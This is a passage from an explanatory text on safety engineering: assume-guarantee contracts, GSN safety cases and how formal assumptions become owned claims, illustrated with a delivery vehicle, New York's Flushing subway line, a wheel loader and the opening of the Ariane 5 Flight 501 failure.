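Even when a component could be built to satisfy its contract, the actual software may not satisfy it. *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (2016) points out that AGREE assumes the lowest-level contracts are true, so engineers must verify them with other tools, often after an error-prone translation by hand. The flight control model also assumed that all components run in step on one clock, which Backes and colleagues considered reasonable based on talking to the designers.

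### Computing proofs and contracts automatically

In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) automate more of the process by splitting the search for an inductive invariant among a system's components. An inductive invariant is a statement that is true at the start, stays true after every step and implies the safety requirement. The paper's first case is a protocol that makes several databases either all commit a transaction or all abort it. An existing tool found an invariant for the whole protocol in 34.82 seconds. It took 6.13, 15.44 and 30.43 seconds for the three components, so the compositional method is slightly faster if the searches run in parallel but slower, at 52 seconds, if they run one after another.

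The gain was larger for a protocol used at the software company MongoDB to keep copies of a database consistent. The tool could not find an invariant for the whole system, and Dardik and Kang's proof by hand took 1,686 steps. The proofs for its three components took 61, 123 and 188 steps, or 372 in total. The tool found only one of the three component invariants, and people supplied the other two, the division into components and all the contracts.

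These contracts form a chain. The first component assumes nothing, and each of the others assumes only what the one before it guarantees, so no residual assumption appears in the composed contract. But in the MongoDB model, servers stop when they fail and never send corrupt messages, and the set of servers never changes. These are also assumptions about the world, but no contract lists them, so an engineer who looked for residual assumptions only in the contracts would miss them.

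Narter and colleagues automated a different step, computing the composed contract itself, expressed only in terms of external quantities. They added the method to Pacti, an open-source tool for contracts, and tried it on their emergency-braking system. The method took a median of 0.93 seconds to compose the supervisor, the vehicle and a component that predicts clearance, and to derive the contract that a replacement supervisor would have to meet. Larger problems can take much longer. In one family of tests with true-or-false quantities, removing two quantities took 0.06 seconds, removing six took 27 seconds, and removing eight exceeded the 600-second limit.

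The results err on the safe side but are often inexact. A computed assumption may be stricter than necessary, so finding evidence for it may take more work than the system requires. A computed guarantee may be weaker than what actually holds. In 16,000 random checks, the method never gave an unsound result. Excluding trivial problems, it produced the exact assumption 35.3% of the time and the exact guarantee 78.6% of the time.

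The emergency-braking case also produced an assumption that nobody had written. The supervisor treats the road as clear when the nearest obstacle is more than 15 m away, and may then command a speed in m/s as low as a tenth of the distance in metres, such as 1.8 m/s at 18 m. The vehicle's contract assumes that any command to keep moving specifies at least 2 m/s. To make the two compatible, Pacti added the assumption that the obstacle is at least 20 m away whenever the road counts as clear.

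Together with the supervisor's own threshold, this means that no obstacle may ever be between 15 and 20 m away. A vehicle driving up to a parked car will violate this assumption. From 20 m the supervisor may command at most 4 m/s, and the vehicle may exceed the command by 0.5 m/s, so after the one-second step the parked car is still at least 15.5 m away, inside the forbidden band. The numbers in the case study are largely illustrative, and the computation correctly finds the weakest condition that reconciles the two contracts. But no evidence from the road could support such an assumption, so the engineers would have to change one of the contracts, for instance by having the vehicle accept slower commands.

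## How does a written safety argument record an assumption?

Combining the delivery vehicle's controller with its perception component left four residual assumptions, about the brakes, approaching obstacles, visibility and the height of obstacles. The people who approve the vehicle may never read the formal contract, so the engineers have to restate these assumptions in the safety case. The most common notation for safety cases has several ways to record an assumption, and only some of them require evidence.

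### The elements of Goal Structuring Notation

Researchers at the University of York created Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of how people argue and on methods that derive a system's requirements from goals. A volunteer working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British organisation, maintains the current definition, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

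An author builds an argument from six main elements. A goal is a claim. A solution refers to evidence and makes no claim of its own. A strategy describes how a group of goals supports the goal above them. A context element refers to a document or explains a term. An assumption is a statement that the author leaves unsupported, and a justification gives the reason for a claim or strategy.

Two kinds of arrow connect the elements. "Supported by" arrows lead down from a goal to other goals, strategies or solutions, and from a strategy to goals. "In context of" arrows lead sideways from a goal or strategy to a context element, an assumption or a justification. An author who draws two subgoals under a goal asserts that the goal is true if both subgoals are. SCSC points out that the drawing documents this assertion but does not make it true.

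Part of the argument for the delivery vehicle could read as follows:

- **Goal G1:** The vehicle stops before it reaches any obstacle.
- **Context C1**, beside G1: "Vehicle" means the model in the design document, as the factory ships it.
- **Strategy S1**, under G1: Argument from the controller's assume-guarantee contract.
- **Justification J1**, beside S1: The contract's guarantee is the same statement as G1.
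- **Assumption A1**, beside S1: The brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² from the moment of the command.
- **Assumption A2**, beside S1: The obstacle does not approach.
- **Goal G2**, under S1: The controller satisfies its contract.
- **Solution Sn1**, under G2: The machine-checked proof.
- **Goal G3**, under S1: The sensors report every obstacle at 20 m or more.

Tools can generate fragments like this from formal contracts, but an author still has to decide which kind of element each assumption should become.

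### Assumptions, context and justifications

SCSC defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", so no "supported by" arrow may start from one. This means that writers cannot attach a test report to A1. If a goal has no support yet, they instead mark it as undeveloped with a small hollow diamond to show that the argument stops there.

The difference affects how reviewers find gaps. SCSC suggests that software could perform some of the simpler checks on an argument's structure, such as looking for claims with nothing beneath them. The sentence about the brakes would fail this check as a goal but pass it as an assumption. An author who lacks evidence for a goal can therefore make the argument look finished by changing the goal's rectangle to the oval used for assumptions.

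An assumption such as A1 changes what the argument claims. Without it, the argument would claim that the proof and the sensors' reports are enough to stop the vehicle, whatever its brakes do. Context can also change a claim, by fixing the meaning of its terms or limiting where it applies. A justification such as J1 only gives an explanation, so deleting it would leave the argument's claims unchanged.

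Tools can exchange arguments through a common model, the *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM)* (2022), from the standards body Object Management Group (OMG). A metamodel defines the kinds of element that a model may contain, and SACM does this for assurance cases written in any notation. SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* matches GSN elements to their SACM counterparts, which the table lists along with the reach of each element.

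| GSN element | Counterpart in SACM | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Claim with the label "assumed" | Its goal or strategy and everything beneath |
| Justification | Claim with the label "axiomatic" | Its goal or strategy only |
| Context that explains something | Claim with the label "axiomatic" | Its goal or strategy and everything beneath |
| Context that refers to a document | Reference to an artefact | Its goal or strategy and everything beneath |

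In SACM, an ordinary goal becomes a claim labelled "asserted", and an undeveloped goal becomes one labelled "needsSupport". An assumption is also a claim, and only its label shows that no support is expected. SCSC describes explanatory context as an axiomatic claim, but the translation program printed in the same document never applies that label.

### Three ways to write down the brakes

Because A1 is marked as an assumption, a reviewer sees at once that the argument depends on the brakes and that the author offers no evidence about them. But the reviewer cannot tell whether A1 is likely to be true, or whether anyone has tried to find out. Rain or worn pads could make A1 false, but neither is recorded in the oval.

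Alternatively, the author could replace A1 with a goal G4 under S1, "the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² on every road in the delivery area", and support it with a braking test report. Suppose the testers made 60 stops on dry asphalt with new pads, and the lowest deceleration was 4.4 m/s². The reviewer would then have evidence to examine. But the diagram shows the report only as a circle with a title in it, like the proof under G2, without indicating that it covers only 60 stops.

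SCSC recommends that the goal directly above a solution state exactly what the evidence shows. Here that goal would be G5, "in 60 stops on dry asphalt with new pads, the brakes always delivered at least 4.4 m/s²". With G5 between G4 and the report, the reviewer can see without opening the report that the argument generalizes from one dry surface to every road.

If nobody has tested the brakes on wet roads, SCSC advises weakening the claim until the evidence covers it, then revisiting every claim above it. One way to do this is to place a context element C2, "operation on dry roads only", beside G1. This limit applies to everything under G1, so G4 now concerns only dry roads and the tests support it much better, although they used new pads.

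The reviewer sees a narrower claim and may object that it is too narrow. (SCSC's example of an over-constrained argument is one for a system that is "safe on Tuesdays".) The reviewer could more easily miss that the argument gives no reason to believe the vehicle will stay off wet roads. A shower could begin halfway through a delivery and lead to the wet-road collision described earlier. To close this gap, the author must add a goal that the vehicle does not operate on wet roads and support it with evidence about a rain sensor or the dispatcher's procedures. Such limits are part of the vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to operate.

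### Claims hidden in context

C2 could mean either that G1 applies only to dry roads, so the argument does not cover rain, or that the vehicle will only be driven on dry roads, which somebody ought to check.

Graydon found this sort of ambiguity in the authoritative definitions of GSN. In the standard example, whose top claim is that a control system is acceptably safe, one context element reads "Control System Definition". Its author may be asserting that the system in use matches the definition, identifying the system that the argument is about, or pointing readers to details. A reviewer has to check the assertion because the top claim is undermined if it is false. Identifying the system is neither true nor false, and the effect of a pointer is unclear because readers could look up anything in the document.

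SCSC's rules do not allow context to contain information meant to support a claim. But Graydon found that a method he helped devise in 2011 treats context as support for claims. In that method, an author who cites a list of hazards as context implicitly claims that the document is a list of hazards for this system and that it has every property the argument needs, such as being complete.

Graydon describes how two reviewers could both fail to check such a claim. The first thinks the context element merely explains the term "hazard list" and sees nothing to check. The second, reviewing a lower part of the argument, relies on the list being complete and believes someone has already checked it. The system could then enter service with a serious hazard that nobody has addressed. The same mistake could happen with C2 if one reviewer reads it as a limit on the claim, while the reviewer of the brakes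 takes it as an established fact about where the vehicle goes.

Graydon proposes that context elements only define terms, in the form "X : Y". Readers would judge the argument as if Y replaced X wherever X appears. An author could not give a term two definitions in the same place or define it circularly. Since a definition cannot be true or false, any claim previously placed in the context would have to become a goal or another element that reviewers know to check. In Graydon's reworked argument for an insulin pump, the claim that the hazard log is complete becomes a separate goal.

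For the vehicle, C2 might become "permitted roads: the roads on the town's delivery list, while dry". G1 would then be only the claim that the vehicle stops in time on permitted roads. If the safety case also has to show that the vehicle stays on them, that claim needs its own goal and evidence. Graydon warns against terms whose everyday meaning could mislead, so "delivery area" would be a poor name here, because the set of permitted roads is empty when it rains.

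Graydon accepted that these definitions would make some arguments wordier, and noted that there were very few published examples to test the proposal against. SCSC has not adopted it. The 2021 standard still allows a context element to be either a reference or a statement, and adds that a contextual statement "makes an assertion in the argument structure". Reviewers of a GSN argument therefore still have to ask what each context element asserts and who has checked it.

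### Confidence arguments

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) separates two arguments that writers often mix. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and how it controls hazards. The confidence argument gives reasons to believe the individual steps of the safety argument. A small black square on an arrow in the argument diagram, called an assurance claim point, marks a step with its own confidence argument. The step may lead from subgoals to a goal, from evidence to a claim, or from a claim to its context or assumptions.

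A confidence argument has to show that there are grounds for a step in the safety argument, that the author has identified the remaining gaps in knowledge, and that these gaps are too small to cause concern. Hawkins and colleagues call such gaps assurance deficits. Their examples for software testing include the possibility that testers do not follow the procedure or unknowingly test a different version of the software.

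The report on the vehicle's brakes could have similar deficits. A square on the arrow between G5 and the report would lead to evidence that the testers calibrated their instruments and used the production brakes. A square between G4 and G5 would be harder to justify, because the author would have to explain why 60 dry stops are informative about every road. Hawkins and colleagues observe that a deficit also shows where evidence against a claim might exist. If someone tested the brakes in the rain, the results might support G4 or refute it.

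The squares also provide a way round the rule that assumptions have no support. An author can put one on the arrow between S1 and A1 and defend the assumption in the confidence argument. SCSC added the squares to GSN in 2021, but its documents differ on whether an assumption can have one on the element itself. The standard allows this for elements that refer to an artefact, such as solutions, while SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) also lists assumptions. (The same revision added symbols for defeaters, which are stated reasons to doubt part of an argument.)

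Confidence arguments can be weak too. One deficit in the original argument for the insulin pump is that a patient might have altered the pump, so that it no longer matches its design document. The confidence argument's response is that these patients are generally responsible, that nobody has reported tampering, and that the pump's own checks would probably reveal it. The lack of reports means little unless somebody has looked for tampering, so the response depends mostly on the pump's checks, which need evidence of their own. Hawkins and colleagues would have authors continue until no reasonable observer would deny that the evidence gives the claim some support, but evidence can meet that standard and still leave the claim in doubt.

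Whether the vehicle stays off wet roads depends on how people operate it, so a confidence argument from the design stage may not settle the question. Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2024), in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*, propose similar markers that would link the design argument to a separate argument about operation. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, now expects better processes to help more than new notations would. The weaknesses he wants to address include confirmation bias and the habit of writing the safety case after the design is finished, neither of which depends much on which symbols the notation uses.

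### Modules and their contracts

G3, the claim about the sensors, still has no support in the fragment. The perception team would argue for it in a separate module, which is a self-contained part of the safety case. In the controller's module, G3 would be an away goal, a copy of a goal that another module supports.

*Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) introduced safety case modules for aircraft whose shared computers can run many combinations of software. Without these modules, a change to one program could mean redoing the safety case for the whole system. Each module has an interface that lists the goals it supports, the goals for which it needs support, and the relevant evidence and context.

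A contract between modules records which goals in one module support which goals in another. SCSC asks the contract's writer to match the goals, check that their contexts are compatible, confirm that every element they refer to exists, and judge whether the support is sufficient.

Kelly compared this arrangement to Jones's rely and guarantee conditions. The goals a module supports correspond to the guarantee, and what it needs from other modules corresponds to the rely condition. But a formal contract relates a component to its environment, whereas a contract between modules relates two pieces of argument. A proof can settle whether a formal guarantee discharges an assumption, because that is a question of set inclusion, but people have to judge whether one English sentence adequately supports another.

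A contract between modules can be invalid even if the perception team's goal matches G3 word for word. This happens if the goal's context includes the formal contract's limits on visibility and obstacle height, but the controller's module has no such limits. SCSC gives the example of a goal that must hold seven days a week and a supporting goal whose context covers only Monday to Friday. Formal composition carries such limits into the result automatically, but in a contract between modules, somebody has to publish them and somebody else has to compare them.

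GSN also forbids a goal from supporting itself, even indirectly. The author therefore cannot draw the camera's speed estimate and the controller's speed limit as two goals that support each other, even though such circular reasoning can be sound by Abadi and Lamport's induction. They can instead write one goal that contains both promises and cite the inductive proof as its solution.

In GSN, assumptions and context apply only to the argument beneath them, whereas formal composition passes residual assumptions up to the whole. A1 is attached to S1, so it covers G2 and G3. It is not repeated beside a higher claim that depends on G1, such as "the vehicle is acceptably safe", so someone who reads only the top of the argument will not see it.

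Kelly had proposed writing each contract as a table. *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, by Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, describes the problems a group of aerospace companies had with this format when they tried out modular safety cases on an aircraft system in 2006. The companies found it hard to fit in all the necessary information, and the table had no place for the strategy that connected the goals. They began writing contracts as small GSN arguments instead, and SCSC now allows both forms.

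In a simplified example from that trial, one module contains the claim that the computer keeps its programs in separate partitions. Another module's argument that programs cannot communicate in unintended ways depends on this claim. Further down in the first module, a context element limits the claim to two partitions, p and q. An engineer who checked only the claim and the context above it would think it covered every partition. Fenn and colleagues therefore require the contract to collect limits from below a supporting goal as well as from above it.

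## How is a formal assumption turned into a claim that someone must support?

An author can record what a proof assumes about the delivery vehicle's brakes in a safety case as an assumption without evidence or as a goal supported by a test report. In both cases, someone must first translate the mathematical statement into English, and a proof checker cannot detect a mistake in that translation.

### From a symbol to an owner

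Turning a formal assumption into a claim takes five steps. Engineers list every assumption that the proof uses, say what each symbol stands for in the world, and rewrite each assumption as a sentence that someone could check. They then choose evidence for each sentence and name an owner, who must supply the evidence and keep it up to date.

The list has to include the tools' assumptions as well as those in the contract. Carnegie Mellon University's *Contracts in System Development* (2023) describes these as "analysis contracts" and notes that they are often implicit. For example, a tool that calculates stopping distances with exact numbers assumes that rounding in the controller's arithmetic makes no important difference.

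In the proof, the assumption about the brakes might read a(t) ≥ 4 for every time t from t₀ until the vehicle stops, where a is the deceleration along the road in m/s² and t₀ is the moment the controller sends its command. Read literally, this is false on every road, because brakes take time to build up pressure. If the brakes do nothing for the first 0.2 s, the vehicle covers another 2 m and needs 19.5 m to stop. That is still within the 20 m available, but the engineers have to change the assumption and redo the proof.

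Slopes cause a similar problem. On a street with a 5% downhill slope, gravity reduces the deceleration by about 0.5 m/s². If the testers made their 60 stops on level ground, the worst result of 4.4 m/s² would become 3.9 m/s² on that street. A checkable version of the assumption might therefore be: "On every street on the delivery list, with a full load and brake pads at least 3 mm thick, the vehicle slows by at least 4 m/s² from 0.2 s after the command until it stops." From this, testers know to find the steepest street, load the vehicle fully and fit worn pads. The claim also needs more than one owner, because the brake supplier can vouch for the braking force and the mechanics for the pads, but only the person who adds streets to the list can vouch for the slopes.

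The same steps give very different results for the vehicle's other three residual assumptions:

| Assumption | Sentence someone can check | Evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility is at least 50 m | Dispatchers stop the vehicle before visibility on its route falls below 50 m | Visibility readings, dispatch records | Delivery company |
| Every obstacle is taller than 30 cm | Everything the vehicle must not hit stands more than 30 cm above the road | None, since a person may be lying down | Perception supplier |
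| The obstacle does not approach | Nobody moves towards the vehicle while it brakes | None, since people do | Controller's engineers |

No evidence could support the last two sentences, so their owners have to change the contracts. The controller's engineers could assume instead that nobody approaches faster than a walking pace of 1.5 m/s. With the brake delay included, the vehicle takes 3.2 s to stop and needs a report at 24.3 m. If the sensors cannot report at that distance, the company can keep the 20 m report and lower the top speed to 8.7 m/s.

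### The Flushing line's book of assumptions

The French firm ClearSy did this kind of translation for New York's Flushing subway line. New York City Transit had hired Thales to equip the line with computers, on the trains and beside the track, that limit how far each train may go. *System level formal verification* (Sabatier and Burdy, 2013) describes ClearSy's proof that trains cannot collide, cannot derail at a wrongly set switch, and cannot exceed their speed limits while under the computers' control. To rule out collisions, ClearSy proved that each train always has a stretch of track to itself, with every switch in it locked, and that the train's brakes can keep it there.

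About half of the effort came before any formal modelling. The team invented scenarios meant to end in a collision and asked the designers why each one would not. It used the answers to derive properties to prove and assumptions to use in the proofs. Another third went into writing models in the formal language B and proving them with the tool Atelier B. The last sixth went into proofreading and writing a "book of assumptions", which translates the formulas back into plain English without the models' variable names. The book defines each assumption precisely, suggests how to test it on the real equipment and names who may validate it, such as specialists in wheel-rail contact.

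Sabatier and Burdy illustrate the method with a signal that protects a switch. An operator who wants to move the switch first turns the signal red. If a train is already close, the system keeps the switch locked for a fixed delay, which is longer than a train needs to stop once its driver can see the red signal. A train that passes the signal triggers a detector, which also keeps the switch locked. The proof needs no advanced mathematics. It shows that by the time the delay ends, the train has either stopped before the signal or set off the detector beyond it.

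The formulas use the letter F for the position of the signal, the last point from which the driver can see it, and the point where detection starts. On the track these are three different places, because the driver loses sight of the signal slightly before reaching it and detection starts slightly after it. Suppose a train is standing in this gap when the operator turns the signal red. The driver cannot see the change and the detector does not register the train, so after the delay the train could move off towards an unlocked switch. The proof is logically correct, but it applies only if the installers put the detection boundary very close to the signal.

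Other assumptions depended on expert judgement. The trains measure their speed partly by counting the turns of an axle that has brakes but no motor, and the project assumed that such an axle can never spin faster than the train is moving. Sabatier and Burdy point out an exception, when a train slows sharply on a slippery rail while the axle is turning fast. The project treated such cases as unrealistic. This may well be right, but only expert opinion supports it, and the proof does not make that opinion more reliable. Writing the assumption down lets a sceptical engineer see which claim to challenge.

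How hard an assumption is to support depends partly on what the proof covers. If the proof leaves out the relay circuits behind the signal, it must assume that turning the signal red with a train nearby always causes the delay. Including the circuits takes more work, but the proof can then assume instead that the installers wired them according to a certain drawing, which an inspector can check by looking. ClearSy included the new system's detailed algorithms in its proof but not the program code or the relay drawings, so somebody else had to show that the code and the circuits behave as the proof assumes.

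Sabatier (2016), in *Using Formal Proof and B Method at System Level*, reports that every plain-language argument ClearSy rewrote in B changed in the process, often because an assumption turned out to be unclearly worded. Less often, the proof exposed a fault in the design. In one case, the calculated braking distance could be wrong if a train initially rolled backwards while its motors were still cutting out. The real slopes probably made this impossible, but nobody had checked them. A second proof for New York City Transit took less than half as much work because ClearSy could reuse its models.

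### Generating the argument from a model

ClearSy's book is a list of assumptions, and someone still has to build the safety argument around it. Other groups have written programs that generate part of the argument. Denney, Pai and Pohl did this for Swift, an unmanned aircraft at NASA's Ames Research Center, in *Automating the Generation of Heterogeneous Aviation Safety Cases* (2011). They wrote the upper part of the argument by hand, from the whole aircraft down through its software and autopilot to the control of the ailerons (the hinged wing surfaces that make the aircraft roll). A program generated the part below it from formal proofs about the software. *Heterogeneous Aviation Safety Cases* (Denney, Pai and Pohl, 2012) presents this as a general method for joining formal and non-formal arguments.

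The result for Swift was a fragment of a preliminary safety case. Even its generated part is only partly formal, because some branches end in a theorem prover's result and others in a person's inspection of a library function. A reviewer who took the whole generated part as proved would overlook those inspections. Denney and Pai address this in *Evidence Arguments for Using Formal Methods in Software Certification* by turning a tool's reasoning into a separate, explicit argument, so that readers can judge whether the tool's output is suitable evidence for the claim it supports.

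*Assurance Aware Contract-based Design for Safety-Critical Systems* (Sljivo, 2018) describes a program that generates arguments from assume-guarantee contracts. For each contract, the program creates a claim that the contract "is satisfied with sufficient confidence" and up to three claims beneath it. The first is that the contract is sufficiently complete, meaning it probably includes every condition it needs to be valid. The second is that its assumptions hold, and the third is that the contracts of the component's parts together imply the contract of the whole. Under the second claim, the program links each assumption to the contract that discharges it. People have to write the argument for residual assumptions.

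The claim about completeness is the hardest to support. Sljivo tried the method on the software that raises the arm of a wheel loader. In the generated argument, unit test results are the only evidence that one of the contracts is complete. Unit tests show how software behaves in conditions that the testers thought of, so they are weak evidence that nobody forgot a condition. Sljivo acknowledges the worry that automation reduces critical thinking and replies that the thinking moves to the engineer who writes the contract, but the program will draw an equally tidy diagram whether or not the engineer has done that thinking.

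AGREE, the tool that checked the contracts of the four flight control computers, has a companion called Resolute (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, *Resolute*). Resolute generates a safety argument from a model of the system's architecture, logical rules for supporting claims, and the results of formal analyses such as AGREE's. Because the contracts and claims are in the same model, designers who change the model can regenerate the argument instead of correcting it by hand.

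An example in Rockwell Collins' *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016) shows how much can depend on what a symbol stands for. Components A and B each assume an input below 20. A guarantees an output below twice its input, and B guarantees an output below its input plus 15. Component C adds two inputs. The system assumes an input below 10 and guarantees an output below 50.

Suppose that A feeds B and that C adds their outputs. If the quantities are whole numbers, the input is at most 9, A's output at most 17 and B's at most 31, so the total is at most 48 and the guarantee holds. If fractions are possible, an input of 9.9 allows outputs of 19.7 and 34.6, which total 54.3. The three contracts are the same in both cases. Anyone who cites the proof in a safety argument therefore has to state whether the quantities are counts, such as numbers of packets, or continuous measurements,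 such as speeds.

Isabelle/SACM, which Yakoub Nemouchi, Simon Foster and colleagues introduced in 2019, puts the safety argument inside the proof assistant Isabelle. Claims can refer directly to definitions and theorems, and Isabelle reports an error if a theorem that the argument cites no longer exists. In their case study, they proved a security requirement for Tokeneer, a system that controls entry to a secure room, and built the argument around that requirement. Linking claims to theorems keeps the argument consistent with the proof, but Isabelle cannot check whether the English wording of a claim means the same as the theorem.

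### Strong and weak contracts

A supplier who sells one component for many vehicles has trouble writing a single list of assumptions, because a list strict enough for the most demanding customer would exclude all the others. Sljivo solves this by separating strong contracts from weak ones. Anyone who uses the component must meet the assumptions of every strong contract, but they need to meet a weak contract's assumptions only if they want to rely on its guarantee. An environment E is correct for the component if E ⊆ A for every strong contract (A, G). Each weak contract must also have at least one correct environment that meets its assumptions, or nobody could use it.

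The delivery vehicle's wet-road contract, which assumes braking of only 3 m/s², could serve as a strong contract, and the original as a weak contract. In a town that met only the strong contract's assumptions, whoever writes the safety case would need less evidence about the brakes but would have to argue that a collision at up to 3.2 m/s is acceptable, which may be much harder.

If a tool treats all weak contracts as ordinary contracts, its check may fail because no single environment meets every assumption. Rewriting each one as "if A, then G" with no assumptions avoids the failure, but then nobody can tell which contracts apply to a particular vehicle or which evidence belongs in its safety case. In *Tool-Supported Safety-Relevant Component Reuse*, Sljivo, Gallina and colleagues therefore made their tools test each weak contract against the actual system.

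They tried this on the wheel loader's arm software, with four weak contracts for loaders that can or cannot drive fast and that have a fixed or an adjustable arm position. For a loader with a top speed of 70 km/h and a fixed position, the check selected the one contract that assumes correct signals from the driver's controls and the speed sensor but assumes nothing about a stored arm position. The tools then used that contract to generate the argument.

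In his thesis, Sljivo compared two loaders that use the same arm software. One works on controlled sites, and the other does more precise work in less controlled places. One weak contract assumed that the arm's angle sensor and its stored position are never wrong. Neither loader met this assumption, and meeting it would have been too expensive for the precise one. Another weak contract assumed an angle sensor accurate to 0.02 radians, among other conditions, and guaranteed that the arm stops within 0.04 radians (about 2 degrees) of the stored position. The precise loader met these conditions with a better sensor and an error-detecting code for the stored position.

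The loader for controlled sites did not meet them. Its safety argument left out the accuracy requirement because a misplaced arm was not considered hazardous there. That is reasonable as long as bystanders stay off the site, but their absence is now also a residual assumption, which the site owner has to support.

### How standards pass assumptions on

A component's supplier often knows little about the vehicle that will contain it. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, allows such a component to be developed as a "safety element out of context". The supplier makes assumptions about what a future vehicle will require of the component and what surroundings it will provide, develops the component to fit them, and hands them over with it. The vehicle's maker must then check the assumptions against the real design. Aviation has a similar arrangement for reusable software.

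A safety element out of context has to be smaller than the complete function it serves. In a truck's fuel gauge system, for example, the software that estimates the fuel level can be such an element, but the whole system cannot. Sljivo, Gallina and colleagues explain that the vehicle's maker must check the assumptions to find out whether it can reuse the supplier's safety evidence as well as the component. If the delivery vehicle's controller came with evidence for roads with slopes of up to 3%, a company whose route included a street with a 5% slope would have to produce more evidence or avoid that street.

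Under the European railway signalling standard EN 50129, a supplier's safety case lists safety-related application conditions, which whoever installs, operates or maintains the equipment must respect. For each condition, the safety case for a larger system that includes the equipment must show that the system fulfils it or add it to its own list. This resembles the rule for composing formal contracts, except that engineers have to judge whether the larger system fulfils a condition, as they do for contracts between safety case modules.

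Both arrangements give each assumption an owner, but the owner may not be well placed to support it. A brake supplier's condition about the thickness of the pads can pass through the vehicle's maker to the delivery company and end up with a mechanic. Each firm has followed the rules by passing the condition on, but the mechanic cannot redesign the brakes if the condition is impractical. Conditions can also accumulate. A company that receives 200 must support 200 claims, and may have had no say in any of them.

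### Objections to safety contracts

Graydon and Bate, in *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, doubt that contracts can support as much of a safety case as their proponents hope. They examine proposals to certify a component once, with a contract for its safety properties, and then reuse the certificate in many systems. Their example is also a truck's fuel gauge system, which matters to safety because a driver who runs out of fuel unexpectedly may lose control of a heavy vehicle.

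Graydon and Bate first argue that some properties do not fit the contract form. A program's running time, for example, depends on the compiler and its settings, the processor and its memory. One of their sample contracts guarantees that a task will finish within 1 millisecond. It assumes that a certain version of a certain compiler produced the program without optimisation, that a certain processor runs it at 196 to 204 megahertz with its caches off, and that nothing interrupts it. Hardly any other system would meet these conditions exactly, so they mark the guarantee "informative only". It can help an engineer choose a component, but the safety case needs new measurements. The delivery vehicle's controller has the same problem, because its reaction time of 0.5 s applies only to one program on one computer.

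Graydon and Bate's second objection is that engineers can never know that a list of assumptions is complete. Nobody can prove that a formal model does not oversimplify the world, and people cannot reliably list everything that their software depends on. For example, a component that briefly blocks all interrupts may be harmless in one system and dangerous in another, and its designer may not think the blocking worth recording. Graydon and Bate conclude that engineers cannot treat a component as safe just because its surroundings meet every listed assumption, and that engineers must also look for unlisted assumptions in each new system.

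The third objection is that a contract does not supply the evidence that a component satisfies it. Safety depends on the machine code running on the actual processor, so engineers have to repeat the functional tests whenever they recompile the program for a new processor. They may be able to reuse a review showing that the test plan covers the requirements, but not the test results. Similarly, a proof about source code applies to the delivered controller only if the compiler translated the code correctly, so correct compilation must be added to the list of assumptions.

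Graydon and Bate suggest keeping contracts but adding two fields to each one. One field would record how much confidence the evidence justifies, and the other would record whether the guarantee is settled or only a design target. They also suggest splitting the argument for a component into a part with evidence that assessors can check once and a template with gaps for evidence from each new system.

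In *Deriving Safety Contracts to Support Architecture Design of Safety Critical Systems*, Sljivo, Jaradat and colleagues accept that no contract is complete in general. They propose judging completeness against a fixed reference such as a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes. They also link each contract to its evidence. To reduce the number of assumptions, they assign some guarantees to a "safety kernel", a small, independent program that checks the output of a larger one.

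One example is an aircraft's wheel brakes, which must respond within 10 milliseconds. The contract guarantees this if the hydraulics take at most 4 milliseconds, the control unit 4, communication between them 0.1 and the emergency mode 1, for a total of 9.1. It also assumes a particular processor and compiler. The engineers added these two assumptions from their knowledge of timing, not from the fault tree, because an analysis of causes can easily leave them out. Checking the contract against the fault tree alone would not have revealed that they were missing.

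Attaching the evidence has a more modest benefit. If the aircraft's maker replaces the processor, engineers can see from the contract that an assumption has failed and that the timing analysis depends on it. Sljivo, Jaradat and colleagues concede that the old timing figures are then nearly impossible to reuse, so they have to be replaced by repeating the analysis.

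## What went wrong on Ariane 5 Flight 501?

Rules for reused components require suppliers to disclose their assumptions so that the builder of the larger system can check them. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, broke up less than 40 seconds after ignition. Its navigation unit came from the older Ariane 4 and had a limit that nobody had checked against the new rocket's flight path. According to Le Lann's *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the loss came to about 370 million dollars and delayed the programme by a year. The European Space Agency and its French counterpart, CNES, appointed an inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, which reported in July 1996.

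### From ignition to break-up

Ariane 5 steers by swivelling its engine nozzles. Its main computer calculates the nozzle commands using data from an inertial reference unit. This unit contains gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer, and it works out the launcher's velocity and attitude (the direction in which it points). Flight 501 carried two of these units with identical hardware and software, one active and the other running as a standby.

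The board's report, Lions (1996), in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, gives the following times, counted from the command to ignite the main engine.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 s | The inertial units enter flight mode |
| About 7 s | Lift-off |
| 36.7 s | The standby unit stops working |
| About 0.05 s later | The active unit stops for the same reason |
| 39 s | The launcher starts to break up, about 4 km above the ground |

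When the active unit failed, the main computer could not switch to the standby, which had already stopped. The active unit was sending diagnostic data, a pattern of bits describing its fault, and the main computer treated this as flight data. It wrongly calculated that the launcher had swung off course, and it moved the nozzles to their extreme positions to compensate. The launcher turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the force of the air tore the boosters from the main stage, and the self-destruct system destroyed the launcher, as it was designed to do.

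Searchers recovered both inertial units from the mangrove swamp and savanna east of the launch pad. The units' memories, the program code and a simulation using the real trajectory all supported the same technical sequence of events. Nobody seriously contested that sequence, so the later dispute was about why people had allowed it to happen.

### A calculation with no use in flight

Before launch, an inertial unit must determine which way is down and which way is north. This process, called alignment, works only while the launcher stands still, because the software treats any movement as sensor error. On Ariane 5, the alignment function kept running for 50 seconds after flight mode began, and so for about 40 seconds after lift-off.

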